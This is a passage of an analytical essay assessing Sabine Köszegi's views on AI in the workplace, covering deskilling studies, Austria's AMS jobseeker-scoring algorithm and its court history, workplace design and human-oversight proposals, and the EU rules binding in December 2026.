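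Köszegi sensibly concludes that AI makes people more efficient only if it suits the task, and that even experts struggle to tell whether it does. But the experiment measured the quality of the consultants' work with AI, not what they could later do without it. It is also older than the date on her slide suggests. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), it first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal published it in March 2026. Some tasks that were beyond GPT-4 will be easy for today's systems.

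Shaw and Nave note as a limitation that each of their experiments covered a single session. In the second, participants could use AI on six puzzles but had to solve one, placed at random, without it. Those with unlimited time got that one right 47% of the time, about the same as the 46% among people in the first experiment who never had AI. This gives no sign that people became worse at thinking for themselves within the session, though nobody would expect a skill to decay over seven puzzles. The comparison is also rough, because the samples were different.

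Köszegi also cites Lee and colleagues (2025) on a decline in critical thinking, but that study relies on people's own reports of how much effort they put in. Her slide on Liu and colleagues (2026) is more relevant. According to the slide, AI assistance reduces persistence and impairs people's performance when they work on their own, but it doesn't indicate how long the impairment lasts.

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from a study that Shaw and Nave cite but Köszegi does not mention in her slides. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several centres who had used AI during colonoscopies, and found signs that they had become worse at doing the examination without it. Because these were experienced professionals doing their normal work, the finding is far more relevant to Köszegi's argument than results from puzzles. But the study was observational, so something else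 that changed over the same period could have contributed.

None of these studies measures innovation. Köszegi's older slides use a comparison of teenagers' short stories, attributed to the psychologist Howard Gardner, as a measure of imagination. In 1990, 64% of the stories had unconventional plots, but by 2011 only 14% did. Generative AI did not cause that decline, because teenagers could not use it until more than a decade later.

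Her best argument for the thesis comes from experiments by Fügener and colleagues, who found that AI advice reduces the knowledge that one person has and others lack. New ideas often come from such knowledge. If a company's engineers all start from the same AI's suggestions, each may produce a better design while the company has fewer different designs to choose from. But Fügener and colleagues studied the accuracy of choices, not invention. The engineers could also use AI to test ideas they otherwise wouldn't have time for, which might give the company more variety than before.

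## How does she want workplaces designed, and who should decide?

Before employers introduce an AI system, Köszegi wants them to settle who will have the power to decide. In her interview with Arbeit&Wirtschaft, she illustrated the danger with an algorithm that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work.

### The AMS algorithm

The AMS started developing the system in 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, a statistical model used ten facts about each case, including the person's age group, sex, education, health problems, caring duties and previous career, and the state of the regional labour market. It calculated how likely the person was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period, and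 assigned the person to a group with high, medium or low chances. It left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing.

Advisers were supposed to discuss the result with the jobseeker and then make the final decision. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS wanted to distribute support more efficiently and give most of it to the middle group.

Köszegi called the algorithm a transparent model of how the labour market treats people. She objected to the AMS using it to decide who should get help, which is an ethical question. Suppose a hundred places on a training course would put 15 more people into work if they went to the middle group, but only five more if they went to the low group. An agency that wants as many people as possible in work will choose the middle group, while one that wants to help those who struggle most may choose the low group, and better data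 can't settle which aim is right. The AMS model predicted who would find work but didn't estimate how much a course would help them.

Köszegi's own example was whether a woman over 50 with hardly any chance of a job should still get training. She argued that society has to answer such questions and cannot delegate them to AI. The AMS had already answered this one when it decided to favour the middle group. The algorithm would have applied that policy in every interview, where it could easily be mistaken for a neutral calculation.

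She also said that the system took some agency and responsibility away from caseworkers, who would otherwise have to judge each case themselves. Austria's data protection authority raised a similar concern when it banned the system in August 2020. It argued that only internal guidelines gave caseworkers the final say, and that because appointments were short, they might routinely adopt the computer's result.

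The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It treated the lawfulness of the data processing as separate from how advisers used the result, which is what concerns Köszegi. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this ruling in 2023. In September 2025 the lower court sided with the AMS again because advisers kept full authority to decide, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court also found that the AMS had trained advisers to make their own assessments and allowed them to correct the score. But the ban came before the nationwide launch, so there was no nationwide record of how often advisers corrected scores.

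The AMS had deleted the system and all its data in 2020, before it won, and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the AMS would not revive the project.

The model was also less accurate than Köszegi's description suggests. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) found that it would have put more than 30% of jobseekers in the wrong group. It tended to place women in the high-chance group by mistake. The AMS did not prioritize that group for support, so some women would have missed out on help.

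### Software that leaves the thinking to the worker

Several of Köszegi's design proposals aim to keep workers thinking for themselves. The simplest is to show the software's advice only after the worker has studied the case and formed a view. It is based on a laboratory experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which 122 people chose between job applicants in five rounds. One group saw a computer's ranking before reading the applications, another saw it afterwards, and a third saw none. Those who saw it afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their self-efficacy grew faster.

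They did not choose significantly better applicants, though. The task was so easy that by the fourth round nearly everyone chose a top candidate. The ranking also agreed with 84% of the late group's initial decisions, and this agreement may have raised their confidence. Nobody tested what happens when the ranking is unreliable. Late advice would at least keep a loan officer in the habit of judging applicants, but she would have to read the whole file first, and the bank would lose the time it hoped to save.

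A "reflection machine" raises facts and counterarguments that don't fit the decision a worker proposes, without recommending a decision itself. If the loan officer rejects the ski instructor because his income is irregular, it could show her his ten good winters and prompt her to explain why they don't count. Köszegi reports that medical experiments with such machines have been encouraging. It is hard to decide when the machine should object. The officer will soon click objections away if they appear with every decision, but an objection that appears only when the machine calculates that she is wrong amounts to a recommendation.

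Köszegi also wants systems to explain their results in language that workers understand, because people who understand a result are more willing to take responsibility for it. In her chapter, she cares less about whether the explanation is exact than whether the user finds it plausible. This is her weakest proposal, because a plausible explanation for a wrong result makes the mistake harder to notice and could feed the illusion of knowledge that she warned hospital managers about.

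Her proposal for training is better. She wants users to see the system make mistakes during training and to understand what error and uncertainty mean. A bank could put wrong forecasts in practice files and show its officers which ones they missed. Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback and rewards gives this approach some support. Köszegi told Arbeit&Wirtschaft that businesses would have to pay for much of the training, because they profit most from automation.

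In the same interview, she said that employers should not create jobs that consist only of monitoring. She gave the example of driving with lane, braking and distance assistants, where people who only have to step in during emergencies stop paying attention and forget how to react. This rule will get harder to follow as AI improves. If software gets 99 out of 100 cases right, an employee who checks all 100 is doing little more than monitoring. To keep employees in practice, the employer would have to let them decide some cases from start to finish, which again takes time.

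### Three levels of oversight

In her 2023 union slides, Koeszegi distinguished three levels of human oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. At the bank, the loan officer approves each loan.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene in the system's design and then monitor its operation. The software approves loans, and a supervisor watches the results and can stop it.
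- **Human-in-command:** people decide when and how to use the system, and can overrule it. The bank's board allows the software to approve loans of up to €2,000 and no others.

According to her chapter, human-in-command is suitable only for fast, frequent, standardized decisions in which a mistake does little harm. Decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a human in or on the loop, and people alone should make those that require a lot of transparency.

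The High-Level Expert Group's 2019 ethics guidelines use human-in-command more broadly, to mean overseeing everything the system does, including its economic and social effects, and deciding whether to use it at all. Such oversight makes sense for dangerous systems too. A hospital needs someone in command of its diagnostic software even if a doctor checks every diagnosis. Köszegi's slides also call human-in-command "out of the loop", which may explain why her chapter restricts it. If it is the only oversight, the system makes each decision by itself, which is acceptable only when little can go wrong.

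### Why managers have to answer for the system

The broader definition fits Köszegi's own view of accountability better. She argues that managers, not the workers who sign off individual decisions, must take responsibility for whether an organization uses a system at all. She draws on Tatiana Cutts, who doubts that human judgment in each case is enough to prevent unjust decisions. Cutts argues that somebody first has to make sure the system considers the right things in the right way, a task she calls gatekeeping.

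A loan officer can't easily do this because she sees one file at a time. If the program rejects customers who would have repaid, she won't find out, because they never get a loan to repay. The bank's managers can compare thousands of files, or grant some loans against the program's advice and see whether they are repaid. They also chose the program and decided how long she has for each file.

Köszegi's chapter also cites Wagner, who warned in 2019 of "quasi-automation", in which a person rubber-stamps an automated decision. Legal safeguards for fully automated decisions no longer apply once a person signs off. An employer could therefore avoid those safeguards by having a powerless worker sign, and then blame that worker when something goes wrong.

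But managers have a conflict of interest as gatekeepers. If a system cuts their costs, they have a reason to approve it even when it treats workers or customers badly, so it is important that others also have a say.

### Designing with the people who will use it

Köszegi told Arbeit&Wirtschaft that the High-Level Expert Group had recommended involving workers when companies automate. Her method is participatory design, in which a company develops a tool together with the workers who will use it. She argued that companies have tools built or adapted for them anyway, so what a tool can do is a design decision. To avoid the mistake of automating whatever is easiest, they could start by asking which parts of the work are tedious and then design jobs that are interesting and leave room for creativity.

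In the same 2023 issue, the Viennese sociologist Jörg Flecker suggested that employees name the stressful tasks they would like to hand over. He added that the outcome depends on whether the company is willing to invest in automating those tasks. If workers can make suggestions but cannot refuse a system, the company may adopt only the suggestions that save it money.

Köszegi's practical example is Caring Robots, a research project funded by the Austrian Science Fund. The project starts with the carer and the person who needs care, along with the institutions around them. Its key values are responsibility, autonomy, care, human dignity and meaningful work. In her union slides, Köszegi contrasted this approach with the common ideas that robots will solve the shortage of carers, that they can learn physical, cognitive and emotional tasks alike, and that sharing care between carers and robots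 will make care more efficient.

These values can conflict. A robot that brings patients their drinks might give a carer time for more meaningful work, but it could also deprive a lonely patient of a visit. Köszegi doesn't explain in her slides how the project resolves such conflicts. She also reports no findings there, so the project doesn't yet provide evidence that her approach leads to better jobs or better care.

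### Four zones for deciding what to automate

In her 2026 talk, Köszegi used a chart adapted from *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a 2025 study by Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University. The chart compares how much knowledge workers want AI to take over a task with how well AI experts think AI could do it.

| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | Green zone: obvious targets for automation | Research opportunity: an unmet need |
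| **Workers don't want automation** | Red zone: politically and ethically sensitive | Low priority |

Köszegi uses the chart to argue for investment in better technology design. She also calls for human-centred work, incentives to empower people instead of automating their tasks, and a reassessment of what work and skills are worth.

The chart is a useful corrective to asking only what AI can do, but it will soon be out of date. As AI improves, tasks move from the right-hand column to the left, and those that were a low priority end up in the red zone. On her slide, Köszegi labels that zone sensitive but doesn't say who should decide what happens there. Workers may also disagree with each other. An experienced clerk may be glad to give up routine work that a beginner needs to learn from. And the chart leaves out cost, although employers might save the most money in the red zone.

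### Is technology fate?

Köszegi's third thesis in the 2026 talk is that technology is not fate. She argues that AI can bring lasting efficiency gains only if companies also invest substantially in their people and the tools strengthen users' autonomy, expertise and self-efficacy.

The word "only" is too strong. As she mentioned to Arbeit&Wirtschaft, banks automated transfers that staff once made by hand. The savings have lasted, even though the automation didn't make any clerk more expert. Her conditions make more sense for work where people still have to judge cases or catch mistakes.

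Even there, cost pressure may favour replacement. Suppose a clerk costs a company €50,000 a year. Software that replaces her costs €10,000 and makes mistakes that cost another €15,000, so the company saves €25,000. If it instead keeps her and spends €15,000 on supportive software and training that make her work worth €30,000 more, it gains €15,000. Replacing her is €10,000 more profitable, even though keeping and supporting her produces better work and she would prefer it. A company that keeps her anyway may lose business to a cheaper competitor.

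Köszegi's best reply would be that the calculation leaves out long-term costs. If losing the clerk's expertise eventually costs the company more than €10,000 a year, keeping her is the better investment. But managers may not foresee that cost, or may have left by the time it arises. Sebastian Klocker, a digitalization expert at the Austrian trade union federation (ÖGB), said in its *Welche Jobs verändern sich durch KI?* (2026) that using AI is always a business decision.

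Like Köszegi, the Vienna Chamber of Labour and a Fraunhofer institute say in a joint study that AI doesn't change work by itself, but they put more emphasis on who controls the technology. News.at's *Dystopie oder Fortschritt* (2026) reports that researchers spent two years working on four scenarios for 2040 with works councils, trade unionists and practitioners. In the two darkest scenarios, corporations and authoritarian governments decide how to use AI, and employees have no say.

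The "Brave New World" scenario is more of a problem for Köszegi's position. In it, regulation has improved and AI systems have become more transparent, as she would like, but people trust the systems so much that they give up their say. The scenarios can't prove her wrong, because they are meant to test policies, not to forecast the future.

Köszegi's thesis that technology is not fate is more convincing for a whole country than for a single company or worker. A country can change the costs that companies face, for example through taxes, labour law or collective bargaining. The thesis is of little use to a clerk whose employer has decided to replace her.

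The Vienna Chamber of Labour (AK) wants workers to have more power over such decisions. When the government presented its AI strategy on 19 November 2026, AK (2026) called for co-determination and a legal right to training, with time off for employees and works councils. It also complained that measures aimed only at supply and competition do not address who bears the costs of adjustment. A month earlier, in *Weiterbildung muss echte Chancen eröffnen* (2026), it had demanded a week of training a year in paid working time for every employee.

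### What is binding in December 2026

Few of Köszegi's proposals are law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. This protects some human involvement, but as the AMS case shows, it is hard to tell whether the person involved has any real influence.

Austrian works councils have stronger rights over some systems. Arbeit&Wirtschaft explained in 2023 that they can veto systems whose capacity for monitoring affects human dignity, and that they have a say when a company introduces systems for assessing staff. These rights come closest to the participation Köszegi wants, but they depend on the type of system, and nobody can exercise them in a company without a works council.

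The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems used to recruit and manage workers as high-risk. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for these systems, partly because technical standards were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), updated in October 2026. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

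Once the rules apply, Article 14 of the Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them and remain aware of automation bias. Employers will also have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, which is much less than letting them help design it. Angela Pfister, an economist at the trade union federation, told Arbeit&Wirtschaft in 2023 that the planned Act was too focused on the market to protect workers effectively. She called for a separate directive with minimum standards and stronger co-determination.

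Neither the data protection regulation nor the AI Act requires employers to delay a system's advice until workers have formed a view, to use reflection machines, or to avoid jobs that consist only of monitoring. The Expert Group's assessment list includes questions about whether a system could cause deskilling and what the organization has done about it, but using the list is voluntary.
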